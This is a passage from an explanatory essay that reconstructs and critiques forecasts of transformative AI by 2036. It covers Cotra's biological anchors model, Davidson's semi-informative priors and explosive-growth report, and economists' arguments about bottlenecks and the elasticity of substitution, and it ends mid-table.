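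Cotra expected spending to rise much faster at first. The most expensive training run to date had cost somewhat over $1 million. She projected $1 billion by 2025, then a doubling every two years until a single run cost 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. She justified that ceiling by comparing it with past megaprojects, including the Manhattan Project, which Alexander put at about 0.5% of American GDP at its height.

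Better algorithms also reduce the computation required. Cotra assumed they would halve it every two to three years, up to a limit that differed between anchors.

The price and spending trends together give the largest training run that anyone would buy in a given year, and algorithmic progress lowers the requirement under each anchor. The probability of transformative AI by year *t* is then

*P*(*t*) = *w*₁*G*₁(*t*) + *w*₂*G*₂(*t*) + … + *w*₆*G*₆(*t*)

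where *w*ᵢ is the weight on an anchor and *G*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that its requirement is affordable by then. The last 10% of the weight adds nothing in any year, because Cotra assumed that if the requirement exceeded every anchor, transformative AI would not arrive this century.

### Where the eighteen percent comes from

We can roughly reconstruct the figure for 2036 from these settings. By then the price of computation would have halved 6.4 times since 2020, so a dollar would buy about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Spending would have doubled five and a half times since 2025, to $45 billion. The largest affordable run would therefore be about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Sixteen years of algorithmic progress would make it as useful as a run 40 to 250 times larger with 2020 algorithms, or between 10³¹ and 10³² FLOP.

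That is far more than the lifetime anchor requires and a little less than the short-horizon median. The genome median is at least ten times larger, and the medium-horizon median is at least 300 times larger. Counting all of the lifetime anchor's 5% and half of the short horizon's 20% gives 15%. The remaining few points have to come from the low ends of the genome and medium-horizon distributions. The long horizon adds almost nothing, since its median is at least 100,000 times too high.

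The 2036 figure depends largely on the assumption that a model can learn transformative work from short lessons. Anyone who is sure that the lessons must last for months should put the chance close to zero, even if they agree with Cotra about brains, chips and budgets. Her own range reflects this kind of disagreement. She thought that a probability anywhere from about 2% to about 45% by 2036 could be defensible, and her plausible medians ran from around 2040 at the most aggressive to around 2090 at the most conservative.

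Her best-guess settings give a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 (which she rounded to 2050) and almost 80% by 2100. When Alexander changed several settings at once to suit his own views, the median moved only to about 2065, but some of his changes partly offset each other. He gave the low-compute lifetime anchor more weight and assumed faster algorithmic progress, but also cut the spending limit to a tenth and assumed that hardware prices would fall more slowly.

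Cotra posted the draft online in September 2020 under the title *Draft report on AI timelines*, warning that the quantitative estimates were "very much in flux" and asking people not to share its graphics on social media. She expected the model to overstate the chances of transformative AI over the next few years, because of obstacles such as regulation, and to understate them more than fifty years out, when researchers would probably have found other routes. She thought it most useful for the period between, which includes 2036. Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard, and in his post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he valued the method more for putting bounds on the date than for pinpointing it.

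### What the reviewers disputed

According to Karnofsky, the technical experts who reviewed the draft found its treatment of task length the most contentious part. Some thought Cotra was too conservative, because they expected that a model could learn the most important tasks, and perhaps all tasks, from short lessons that take little compute. Karnofsky agreed that she was too conservative, but he kept his own dates close to hers because he preferred to be cautious about a claim this large. *AI timelines by bio anchors* (Aldred, 2022) lists an external review by Jennifer Lin and comments by David Roodman among the responses to the report.

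The reviewers' objection would raise the 2036 figure more than almost any other change. If we moved the medium horizon's entire 30% weight to the short horizon, and half of the short-horizon distribution were affordable by 2036, as in the reconstruction above, the short horizon alone would contribute 25 percentage points. In August 2022, Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 to 35%.

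There is now some evidence about task length, which Alexander discussed in a second essay, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). The evaluation group METR gives AI models tasks and measures how long the same tasks take skilled people. Alexander wrote in February that models could already do most tasks that take a person seconds, were progressing through those that take hours, and had nearly reached those that take a full day.

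Alexander concluded that a horizon of seconds was too short, since models had passed that point without transforming the world. He also thought a horizon of years was unnecessary, because people can divide most projects into parts that take less than a year. That leaves a horizon of hours to days, close to the middle of Cotra's range. Using only that anchor hardly changes the model's median.

But METR measures the length of the tasks a finished model can do, while Cotra's horizon is the length of each lesson during training. A model could learn mainly from short lessons and still do tasks that take a person a day, just as the essay-writing model learns from sentences. If today's models learned to do long tasks this way, their progress supports the reviewers who thought Cotra too conservative, and she should have given the short horizon more weight.

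### The forecast against the record

The trends are easier to check. In a 2025 report card, John Crox compared the assumptions of a later model with Epoch AI's measurements for 2020 to 2025 and with companies' plans for the next few years. The model was Davidson's 2023 extension of Bio Anchors, which allowed for AI speeding up its own development and moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Most of Crox's criticisms also apply to Cotra's model, and Alexander used them to work out what had gone wrong with her forecast.

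Cotra and Davidson both came fairly close on spending and hardware prices. Cotra more or less predicted the enormous construction of data centres that followed, which is a considerable success given that the most expensive training run at the time had cost about a million dollars. Both left out changes in how long training runs last. Their serious mistake was to expect algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, when it improved by about 200% a year.

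The combined measure is effective compute: the amount of computation in a training run multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Alexander reports that Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, while the measured rate was 10.7-fold. (Of that, computation itself grew 3.6-fold, which happens to be the same number, and algorithms contributed the other factor of three.)

A simplified calculation, which neither Cotra nor Alexander made, shows how much the growth rate matters. Suppose effective compute has to rise by a factor of 10¹², roughly the gap between GPT-3's training run, at about 10²³ FLOP, and the medium-horizon requirement. At a constant 3.6-fold a year, the rise takes 12 ÷ log₁₀ 3.6, or about 22 years, and ends in 2042. At 10.7-fold a year, it takes about 12 years and ends in 2032.

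Cotra's median was later than 2042 because her trends slow down. Her settings give an average rate of about 3.6-fold a year between 2020 and 2036, including the thousandfold jump in spending that she expected by 2025, but only about 2.4-fold a year after 2025. The faster rate may not last either, since spending can't outgrow the economy forever. Crox did the calculation properly, by putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, and got AGI in 2030. His result still depends on the anchors, because the record of the past few years can show how fast effective compute is growing but not how much of it a transformative model needs.

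Cotra got algorithmic progress badly wrong. She acknowledged that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. Her principal source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), for which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI retrained image-recognition systems from 2012 to 2019. They found that the best system of 2019 needed 44 times less computation to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, which means the computation required had halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two or three years because researchers could work directly on a narrow image-recognition benchmark but had no such benchmark for transformative AI.

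Her adjustment explains only part of the error. A halving every 16 months is an improvement of about 68% a year, still much slower than the tripling that Epoch AI measured. The larger problem was the choice of task, because matching AlexNet was easy by 2019. Alexander cites later research showing that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones.

Computer chess shows the same effect. In a discussion that Alexander reproduces, Christiano estimated that modern chess software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the computation the winner used. By that measure, two decades of software progress mattered much less than hardware progress, which would have cut the cost of computing more than a thousandfold. But nobody could reach the standard of 2015 by running the 1995 program on more computers, so by that measure software mattered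 far more. Cotra needed to know how fast algorithms were improving at the frontier, but her main source measured how little computation they needed to repeat an old result.

Cotra could also have allowed for uncertainty in her trends, each of which is a single number, as she did for her anchors, which are wide distributions. Matthew Barnett criticised this in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* (2022). Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, called the model overconfident for the same reason and correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed. If she had given algorithmic progress a range that included tripling every year, the model would have shown a higher chance of early arrival. It gave only about an 8% chance before 2030, whereas Crox's corrected version now gives 2030 as its main estimate.

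### Is it only Moore's law?

While Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected biological comparisons altogether, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist made a narrower objection in *On bio anchors*, arguing that the whole model rests on one assumption, that Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computing, will continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, somebody will eventually be able to afford any amount of it, even enough to rerun animal evolution, so the biological comparisons have very little effect on the conclusion.

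Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, such as no meteor hitting the earth first, and that a model can still be informative once we grant them. Cotra's model assumes continued progress in hardware and uses it to estimate a date, which the assumption alone doesn't provide. Alexander also thought that AI was on course to reach human level before Moore's law ended, in which case its end would not matter much.

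The objection is stronger for 2100 than for 2036. In the reconstruction above, effective compute grows by eight to nine orders of magnitude between GPT-3 and the largest run affordable in 2036. Rising budgets account for about 4.7 of them, better algorithms for about two, and cheaper hardware for 1.9. If hardware prices had stopped falling in 2020, the largest run would have been about 80 times smaller. This would have removed much of the short-horizon probability but left most of the lifetime anchor's 5%. So for 2036, Cotra was mainly predicting that companies would spend tens of thousands of times more on a training run than they had in 2020.

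Nostalgebraist complained more generally that a forecast with so many parts could depend on one or two numbers that its author had barely studied. His secondary example was algorithmic progress. Alexander concluded that nostalgebraist had been wrong about Moore's law but right about algorithmic progress, because it turned out to be "where all the action was".

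## The prior from past effort alone: eight percent by 2036

Cotra's worst error was in algorithmic progress, one of the many details that her model needed. Davidson left such details out. He imagined someone who had been in isolation since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a research field. Once a year this person learns how many people are working on AI, how much computation they are using, and whether they have built AGI. Davidson asked how likely this person should have thought it in 2021, having always heard that AGI had not been built, that it would be built by the end of 2036.

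The hermit has never heard of GPT-3, read any surveys of experts, or learned how many steps remain. The hermit's estimate is therefore a prior, a probability assigned before looking at the detailed evidence. Davidson called it "semi-informative" because the hermit knows roughly how ambitious research projects tend to go.

### The sunrise problem

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of the past *N* days. He assumed that the chance of a sunrise is the same every day, but we start with no idea what it is, so every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Updating on *N* sunrises then gives a probability of (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2) for the next one. We get the same answer by adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, and taking the fraction of days on which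 the sun rose.

For AGI, the repeated event is another year of failure. After 64 such years, from 1956 to 2020, the chance of one more is 65/66. The chance that all sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 fail is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80

because each denominator cancels the next numerator. Laplace's rule therefore gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, the same figure that Karnofsky read off the survey of AI researchers.

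Davidson thought this much too high. Under the rule, the researchers at Dartmouth, with no years on record, should have expected an even chance of AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. The answer also depends on the length of each trial. If a trial is a month instead of a year, the ten-year chance rises to 99%, because the first trial gets an even chance however short it is.

When Davidson announced his work on the EA Forum, in *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, one reader defended the plain version of Laplace's rule. The reader pointed out that the Dartmouth researchers really had been wildly optimistic, and that by now it hardly matters whether we count in days or years. Davidson replied that the choice of unit stops mattering only after so much time that the rule would have led us to expect AGI long ago. He added that a poor record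 should count against a rule. Someone who began with 80% confidence in Laplace's rule and 20% in AGI being impossible would by 2020 be more than 90% sure that it was impossible.

### A lower starting chance

Davidson kept Laplace's method but let the starting chance vary. If the probability of success on the first trial is 1/*k*, then after *n* failures the probability of success on the next trial is

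1/(*k* + *n*/*v*)

Here *v* is the number of imaginary successes counted before the real trials begin, and it determines how much those trials change our first guess. If that guess is 1/100, a hundred failures lower it to 1/200 when *v* is 1, to 1/110 when *v* is 10, and to 1/1,100 when *v* is 0.1. Davidson found the changes for 10 and 0.1 unreasonable and mostly used 1. Laplace's rule is the case where *k* is 2 and *v* is 1.

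With *v* at 1, the fractions cancel as they did before, and the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is

*m*/(*k* + *n* + *m* − 1)

The value of *k* matters most, but Davidson could not measure it directly. He instead looked at four reference classes, groups of past or current projects that resemble AGI in some respect. The last column below shows the formula's result for each of his values of *k*.

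| Reference class | First-trial probability, per year | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; cautiously 1/300; optimistically 1/50 | Above 0.5%; 4%; 12% |
| Transformative technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 9% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 8% |
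| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | About 6% |

He considered the first class the most relevant. The eleven major achievements of science and engineering he listed had taken a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, he cautiously gave AGI only a 25% chance of being developed in the first hundred years of effort, which corresponds to a first-year chance of 1/300.

The second class is a check against absurd results. Davidson supposed that researchers were pursuing about ten transformative technologies in 2020. If each had a first-trial probability well above 1/100, we should expect implausibly many of them to succeed each decade. For the third class, he assumed that only two developments in history had been comparable to AGI, and spread them over time in proportion to technological progress. The conjectures have the best data, collected by AI Impacts, but proving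 a theorem isn't much like building AGI.

Davidson settled on 1/300, "perhaps higher", within a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. He called all four arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. His reviewers suggested other reference classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply. Anyone who puts AGI in that class will start far below 1/300, though the class also includes flying to the Moon, which people have achieved. The choice of reference class affects the answer more than anything else in the calculation, and the formula provides no way to make it.

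The reader on the EA Forum also suspected double counting. We may call AGI "highly ambitious" only because 65 years of work have failed to produce it, in which case the failures lower the probability twice. Davidson answered that the description would already have fitted in 1956, since AGI would automate nearly all labour. He conceded that knowing about the failures might have made his range too low.

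### The calendar-year case

With *k* at 300, the probability of AGI in any year after *n* failures is 1/(300 + *n*). That is 1/364 for 2021, after 64 failures, and it falls to 1/379 for 2036. Over the sixteen years the formula gives 16/(300 + 64 + 15) = 16/379, or 4.2%, which matches Davidson's own result. (Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the method, gives 4% as the first-trial probability itself. That is a slip, and would put the chance by 2036 at about 15%.)

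The 64 years of failure barely lower the estimate here. If research had begun only in 2021, the chance of AGI in its first sixteen years would have been 16/315, or 5.1%, and the failures reduce that by less than a percentage point. A first-trial probability of 1/300 means expecting AGI to take about three centuries, so 64 years without it is unsurprising. The failures lower the estimate much more when the first-trial probability is high. Under Laplace's rule, they cut the sixteen-year chance from 94% to 20%.

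Davidson argues that the record of failure alone can't justify a very low probability of AGI, in reply to people who say it can't be near because researchers have tried for so long. To put the probability at only half a percent by 2036, someone would have to have thought in 1956 that AGI would probably take about three thousand years.

Moving the start of the count from 1956 changes the 4.2% little, as long as early years count for less than recent ones. People have been trying to automate their work since antiquity, so the count could start in 5000 BC. If every year counts equally, that adds almost seven thousand failures and cuts the estimate to 0.2%, but it assumes a year in the Bronze Age held as many chances of inventing AGI as 2020 did. Davidson instead weighted each year by its technological progress, which he measured by growth in French GDP per person, with an average year since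 1956 counting as one trial. The millennia before 1956 then amount to just 139 trials, and the estimate is 3.1%. Weighting by world population or by economic growth gives 2.9% or 2.7%. Starting in 2000, about when a billion dollars could first buy a computer as powerful as a brain, gives 4.8%.

### Counting research and computing

A calendar year is a crude measure of research effort, because far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson's second version defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total years of work that researchers have put into AI. He used percentages because he was unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort required. If each trial were a fixed amount of work, most of the probability in a fast-growing field would fall within a few late decades, and he saw no basis for such a precise forecast.

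To convert 1/300 a year into the new unit, he assumed that this probability applied to a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research between 1930 and 2014. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year. At that pace, a year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many 1% steps as a year in an ordinary field, so the 64 years up to 2020 count as roughly 159 ordinary years and the next sixteen as 40. The formula gives 40/(300 + 159 + 40 − 1), or 8%. Faster growth increases both the past failures and the future chances of success, but with *k* as high as 300 the added chances matter more. If ordinary growth is instead taken to be 8.6% a year, as in some of the faster-growing fields, the figure drops to 5.1%.

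In the third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run so far. To convert between research and computation, Davidson used the OpenAI study of image recognition that had also misled Cotra. He estimated that doubling all past research was equivalent to about five doublings of computation. The largest run had grown by nearly 18 orders of magnitude since 1956, if we start from the computation one dollar bought that year. By his conversion, this amounts to about 190 ordinary years of failure. The period to 2036 would add about 37 years' worth of trials if the largest run then cost $100 million, or 69 if it cost $100 billion. The formula gives probabilities of about 7% and 12% for these two cases.

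Davidson also used biological estimates from Cotra and Carlsmith to set the first-trial probability. In one variant, the count starts when developers first use 10²¹ FLOP, enough to run a brain for two weeks, and the chance of AGI reaches one half at 10⁴¹ FLOP, Cotra's estimate for the whole of evolution. GPT-3 had used only about 300 times the starting amount, so there were few failures to count, and the chance of AGI by 2036 was 17%. Averaging four approaches based on computation gave him 15%.

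### From three rules to eight percent

Davidson combined the three versions by giving each an initial weight of 30% and leaving 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then shifted weight towards the views under which AGI was less likely to have arrived by 2020. His low and high estimates change several settings at once.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, per year | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
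| Weight on a late start | None | 15% | 80% |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on research effort | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computing | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Cost of the largest training run in 2036 | Not used | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Davidson said he chose the weights by intuition, and the central figure is 7.5% before rounding. When we recompute it from his settings, the variant based on evolution contributes nearly three of those percentage points, although it starts with only 15% of the weight. Without any of the computing rules, the same procedure gives about 5%. So the 8% is not fully independent of Bio Anchors, and someone who knew only how much effort had gone into AI would arrive at a somewhat lower figure. However, Davidson forecast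 spending much more cautiously than Cotra, who expected a billion-dollar training run eleven years sooner.

Ruling out the early years makes a bigger difference. The hermit can't rule out AGI arriving in 2021 or 2022 from the yearly bulletins, but anyone who had used the AI systems of 2021 could. Davidson calculated that excluding every year up to 2025 lowers his central estimate from 8% to 4.6%. For a reader in 2021 who was confident that AGI was at least five years away, 4.6% was the better starting point.

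### Is research a series of repeated trials?

Epoch AI's guide also appeared on the forum LessWrong, as *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, where one commenter called conclusions from the model worthless. The commenter argued that the first attempts at any invention have essentially no chance of success, and later ones have little more, until the prerequisites are in place and success becomes almost inevitable. Another commenter countered that Thomas Edison tested thousands of materials for a light-bulb filament, with about the same chance of success each time. The first replied that Edison came at the very end of the electric light's development, when dozens of working designs already existed, and that thousands of ancient Greek inventors could have worked for centuries without producing an electric light.

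The critic is right about light bulbs, and Davidson agreed that a constant chance per trial is unrealistic. His longest discussion of the problem is in a reply to two of his academic reviewers, the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser. His main defence is that we can ignore the trials and read the formula as a statement of how much effort we think AGI will take. With *k* at 300, it gives an even chance that AGI needs more than 299 years of work and a one-in-three chance that it needs more than about 600. Someone can hold exactly these beliefs if they are certain that AGI will come suddenly once the prerequisites are ready but have no idea when that will be.

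He also tested models in which AGI requires several separate achievements. Keeping the chance of success in the first hundred years fixed, he found that requiring two achievements raises the calendar-year figure from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring a hundred raises it to 6.9%. The figure rises because success in the early years becomes very unlikely, which shifts probability to later years.

These models assume that nobody knows how many achievements are still missing. If we knew that three unrelated ones remained, and that researchers had failed at each for 64 years, even Laplace's generous rule would give a 20% chance of each and a 0.8% chance of all three by 2036. Such information would far outweigh the prior. Karnofsky's advisers were looking for it in 2016 when they drew up their list of core open problems.

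The calendar-year rule also ignores progress in AI. If 2026 ends without AGI, the rule will put the chance by 2036 at 10/379, or 2.6%, down from 4.2% at the end of 2020. AI systems improved enormously over those six years, but the hermit would know only that six more attempts had failed.

### Can one probability express this much doubt?

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern, another of the reviewers, thought Davidson's was the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI would arrive. If the aim was a single figure, he considered this one as reasonable as any, but he would not have bet money on it. (The economist Robin Hanson also reviewed the full report.)

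Halpern objected mainly to the aim of producing a single probability. We might give heads a probability of one half because we know a coin is fair, or because we know nothing about the coin, and the number alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. Davidson's averaging loses the same information. Halpern wanted to keep a set of probability distributions, each with its own weight, and to ask what someone should do in light of all of them. He also worried about factors nobody had thought of, and about events that would change the odds midway, such as a government hostile to AI research or an attack on a country that seemed close to AGI.

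In his reply, Davidson used a made-up example to show that the choice of decision rule can matter a great deal to a grantmaker. Suppose that funding AI safety research is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far off, while not funding it is worth 1 either way. AGI is far off in four of five equally credible forecasts and near in the fifth. Funding is then worth 3/5 on average, less than the 1 from not funding, so a funder who maximises expected value does not fund the research. Halpern preferred to minimise regret, the gap between what we get and the best we could have got. Funding risks a regret of 1 and not funding risks a regret of 2, so a funder who wants to keep the worst regret small funds the research.

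Halpern's objection is a reason not to treat 8% as a precise measurement, but one can accept it and still act on the possibility of early AGI. Davidson accepted that his estimate probably left out important considerations and said he had started with the simplest analysis. A fuller analysis would have to assign values to actual grants, which he had not attempted.

### What Karnofsky took from it

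Karnofsky used Davidson's work to decide how sceptical to be at the outset, which he called the burden of proof. If AGI by 2036 started out with a one-in-a-million chance, no survey or compute forecast could make it likely, because the forecast would always be more likely to be wrong. He concluded from Davidson's figures that the burden of proof was not enormous.

The range supports him, since even its low end is 1%, and the prior for transformative AI, the looser milestone, should if anything be higher. But "not enormous" covers a wide range. A reader who starts from 8% needs only weak evidence to pass ten percent, while one who starts from 1% needs evidence about eleven times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't.

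## Economic growth, past hype and the claim of a special century

The remaining rows in Karnofsky's summary table cover the history of economic growth, past hype about AI, and the objection that no particular century is likely to be the most important one. None of them gives a probability of transformative AI by 2036. Karnofsky used them to ask whether an estimate like his is so strange that we should dismiss it, however good the surveys and compute forecasts look.

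Economic growth is relevant to the estimate because transformative AI should speed it up enormously. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, and Karnofsky thought PASTA might raise that to 100% a year or more. Cotra defined transformative AI by its effect on growth, so if economists had strong reasons to expect growth to stay at a few percent a year until 2100, those would also be strong reasons to reject her forecast.

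### Growth since 10,000 BCE

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020), a researcher at Open Philanthropy, compiled estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, going back twelve thousand years. In 1990 dollars, his series rises from $1.6 billion (four million people living on $400 a year each) to $73.6 trillion in 2019. The early figures are very rough. Roodman quotes two population historians, whose work is widely used, jokingly conceding that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

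Over this period growth itself sped up. As Davidson noted in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Open Philanthropy's second report on the subject, the growth rate took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% a year to 0.3%, and only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Leaving out random shocks and depreciation, Roodman's equation for this is

growth rate = *s* × *y*ᴮ

where *y* is gross world product and *s* is a constant. If *B* is zero, the growth rate never changes. In the technical paper behind his post, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), Roodman estimated *B* at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%.

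Roodman's explanation is that people can share ideas. A world that doubles its workers, factories and skills can produce twice as much. If it also doubles its technology, it produces four times as much, because every factory can use the same idea at once. That output pays for four times the investment, and in his worked example the next generation produces 36 times the original output.

Any *B* above zero implies the absurd result that output becomes infinite after 1/(*B* × *g*) years, where *g* is the current growth rate. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to world population and, apparently as a joke, gave Friday 13 November 2026 as the date it would become infinite. Population has not followed the curve. Its growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

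Roodman's growth model still predicted infinite output after he added random shocks, such as plagues that set growth back, which he had hoped would make that outcome avoidable. The median date was 2047, and the chance of never reaching infinity was about 1 in 10⁶⁹. He did not take this literally, but he concluded that the world economy is less stable than it looks and might accelerate again, most plausibly through AI, or collapse.

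Karnofsky's table summarises the result of Roodman's model as explosive growth, meaning more than 30% a year, by 2043 to 2065. According to Davidson, the model gives a 10% chance of reaching that rate by 2034, 30% by 2039, 50% by 2043 and 90% by 2065. Karnofsky's range therefore leaves out the earlier half of the distribution. Linear interpolation between the 2034 and 2039 figures gives about 18% by 2036, which happens to match Cotra's figure for transformative AI.

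Karnofsky was right not to use Roodman's projection of infinite output in 2047, because the curve no longer fits. The data end in 2019, and for output to reach infinity 28 years later, growth in 2019 would have needed to be 1/(0.55 × 28), or 6.5% a year. World output had doubled in the previous 19 years, which is about 3.7% a year, and at that rate the formula gives a date about fifty years away. In Davidson's version, which starts from recent growth and gives ancient data less weight, explosive growth came about forty years later. Roodman had found the misfit himself. When he projected each figure from the data before it, actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of his simulations, while the figures since 1990 were all low.

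### Why growth stopped speeding up

Davidson thought the acceleration had depended on a feedback loop that broke around 1880. A much simpler model than his shows how. Suppose we start with one unit of technology and one worker, output equals technology times workers, and every worker adds one unit of technology per generation. The growth of output then depends on where new workers come from.

| Number of workers | Output over four generations | Growth |
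|---|---|---|
| Rises by one for each unit of output | 1, 4, 24, 300 | Speeds up |
| Doubles every generation, whatever the output | 1, 4, 16, 64 | Steady |
| Stays the same | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Slows down |

Until the late 19th century, more output meant more food, more people and eventually more ideas. Then people in industrial countries began to have fewer children as they became richer. The population kept growing, but extra output no longer made it grow faster, and growth in income per person settled at around 2% a year. The United Nations expects population growth to slow this century. Davidson thought that without advanced AI, economic growth would probably slow with it.

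AI that could do any job would restore the loop. Companies could spend their profits on more AI systems, which they can't do with people, so the number of workers would again rise with output. This can happen even though ideas are getting harder to find, a trend for which economists have good evidence. The small model includes this trend, since its technology keeps doubling only if the number of workers doubles too.

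The historical evidence for the loop is interesting but thin. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had been isolated from one another for ten thousand years, from Eurasia to tiny Flinders Island. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by initial population, which had a 1 in 120 chance of happening by luck. However, most papers on very long-run growth describe a single jump around the industrial revolution, and the ancient data are too poor to settle which account is right. A single jump would give us less reason than the loop does to expect another jump soon.

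Even if the loop is real, we can't use it to predict when AI will arrive. Korinek, an economist who studies AI, agreed with Davidson about this in *Comments on GWP Growth*, his review of an earlier draft. Roodman's curve depends on output creating workers, which stopped happening around 1880 and would resume only when AI can replace workers. The projection is therefore trustworthy only if something close to transformative AI already exists. Korinek compared such extrapolations to tracing the size of living things from single cells to dinosaurs and predicting animals tall enough to grasp the moon.

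### Davidson's own odds

Davidson concluded that explosive growth this century has a probability of more than 10%. In an appendix he put his own figure at about 30%, and added that on another day he might have said 15% or 60%. He gave:

- a 45% chance that by 2080 developers build a "virtual worker", an AI that can do any task a top human worker could do remotely;
- an 80% chance that such AI would tend to cause explosive growth;
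- a 75% chance that no unforeseen bottleneck would prevent it.

Multiplied together, these come to 27%. Davidson added about one percentage point to allow for explosive growth without such AI, then rounded up.

Davidson gave Cotra's forecast 70% of the weight behind his 45% estimate and divided the rest between expert surveys and his own prior based on past effort. Because he took his dates from these sources, his growth report can't confirm theirs. He claimed only that economics gives no good reason to dismiss those dates for this century.

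Economists who forecast long-run growth had given explosive growth hardly any chance. In the most thorough survey Davidson could find, every expert was at least 90% sure that average growth in income per person would stay below 5% a year until 2100. He pointed out that the survey showed them data only from 1900 onwards and did not mention AI. Nobody knows how much their forecasts would have changed if the survey had included earlier data and asked about AI.

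### What the reviewing economists disputed

Benjamin Jones, who reviewed the final report, praised its balance but thought 30% growth "very unlikely". Davidson had argued that growth had already risen tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, so another tenfold rise would have a precedent. Jones replied that the ratio depends entirely on which ancient figure we choose. If we chose 0.03%, growth would have risen a hundredfold, but nobody would take that as evidence that 300% growth is possible. He thought it safer to conclude from history that growth can rise by about three percentage points. Davidson answered that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to rule out 3% growth.

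Jones also asked what such growth would involve. After 25 years of 30% annual growth, people would be about 700 times richer (he rounded this up to 1,000), while average American income today is only about 100 times what a person needs to avoid starving. Each doubling would require replacing old equipment, and its owners and the people trained to use it would try to stop that. He found a single decade of 30% growth more plausible.

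Korinek questioned whether gross world product was the right measure. It counts what humans consume and invest in, so most of what AI systems used for themselves would not appear in it. He thought it quite possible for AI to take off while the human economy stagnated, or even shrank if AI systems bid up the price of energy. Transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense could then arrive without meeting Cotra's definition.

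### No acceleration now

The simplest argument against transformative AI arriving soon is that growth figures show no sign of it. Electricity, industrial chemistry and computers each transformed daily life, but an interviewer in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* observes that it is hard to find any of them on a chart of American growth, which has stayed near 2% a year for more than a century.

The economist William Nordhaus reasoned that if fast-improving information technology were about to dominate the economy, wages, productivity and capital's share of income should already be changing in particular ways. He ran seven tests for such changes on American data up to 2014. Five showed no movement towards explosive growth, and the other two showed movement so slow that explosive growth would arrive around 2100. In response, Davidson lowered his probability of explosive growth by 2040 but barely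 changed his view of the second half of the century. He thought the data were too broad to pick up machine learning, which was then a tiny sector growing very fast.

Karnofsky called this line of argument reasonable and wrote that it made him especially sceptical of forecasts for "2036 and earlier". So although he cited economic growth mainly to defend his estimates for the century, it also lowered his near-term estimate, by an amount he did not specify.

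The growth figures are better evidence against explosive growth by 2036 than against transformative AI by then. Davidson cites work by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson suggesting that a technology's economic effects can lag decades behind its leading edge. If so, a laboratory could have PASTA while measured economic growth was still normal.

### How much does a bottleneck cost?

Most later critics have focused on bottlenecks, the things AI can't speed up. Jones had already argued that when we become very good at producing one thing, its price falls and we spend our money on whatever is still hard to produce. For example, in 2018 one Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a combine harvester, but corn is now so cheap that the effect on national income is small. Agriculture has shrunk from about half of the American economy to a couple of percent.

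Jones calculated that if AI did half of the economy's tasks and became infinitely productive at them, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson calculated a fourfold increase for the same case. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post about another economist's work, reports that output would rise by 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which that economist took to be half of all inputs, and that the change would take decades.

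These figures differ so much because of one number, the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily more of one thing can make up for a shortage of another. In the standard formula, if AI makes a share *f* of all tasks free and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − *f*))ʳ, where *r* = σ/(1 − σ)

A decade of 30% annual growth multiplies output by about 14. The last column of the table below shows how many of the economy's tasks AI would have to make free to achieve that.

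| Elasticity (σ) | Output if half of tasks become free | Matches the figure from | Tasks needed for a decade at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.19 times | *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* | 99.997% |
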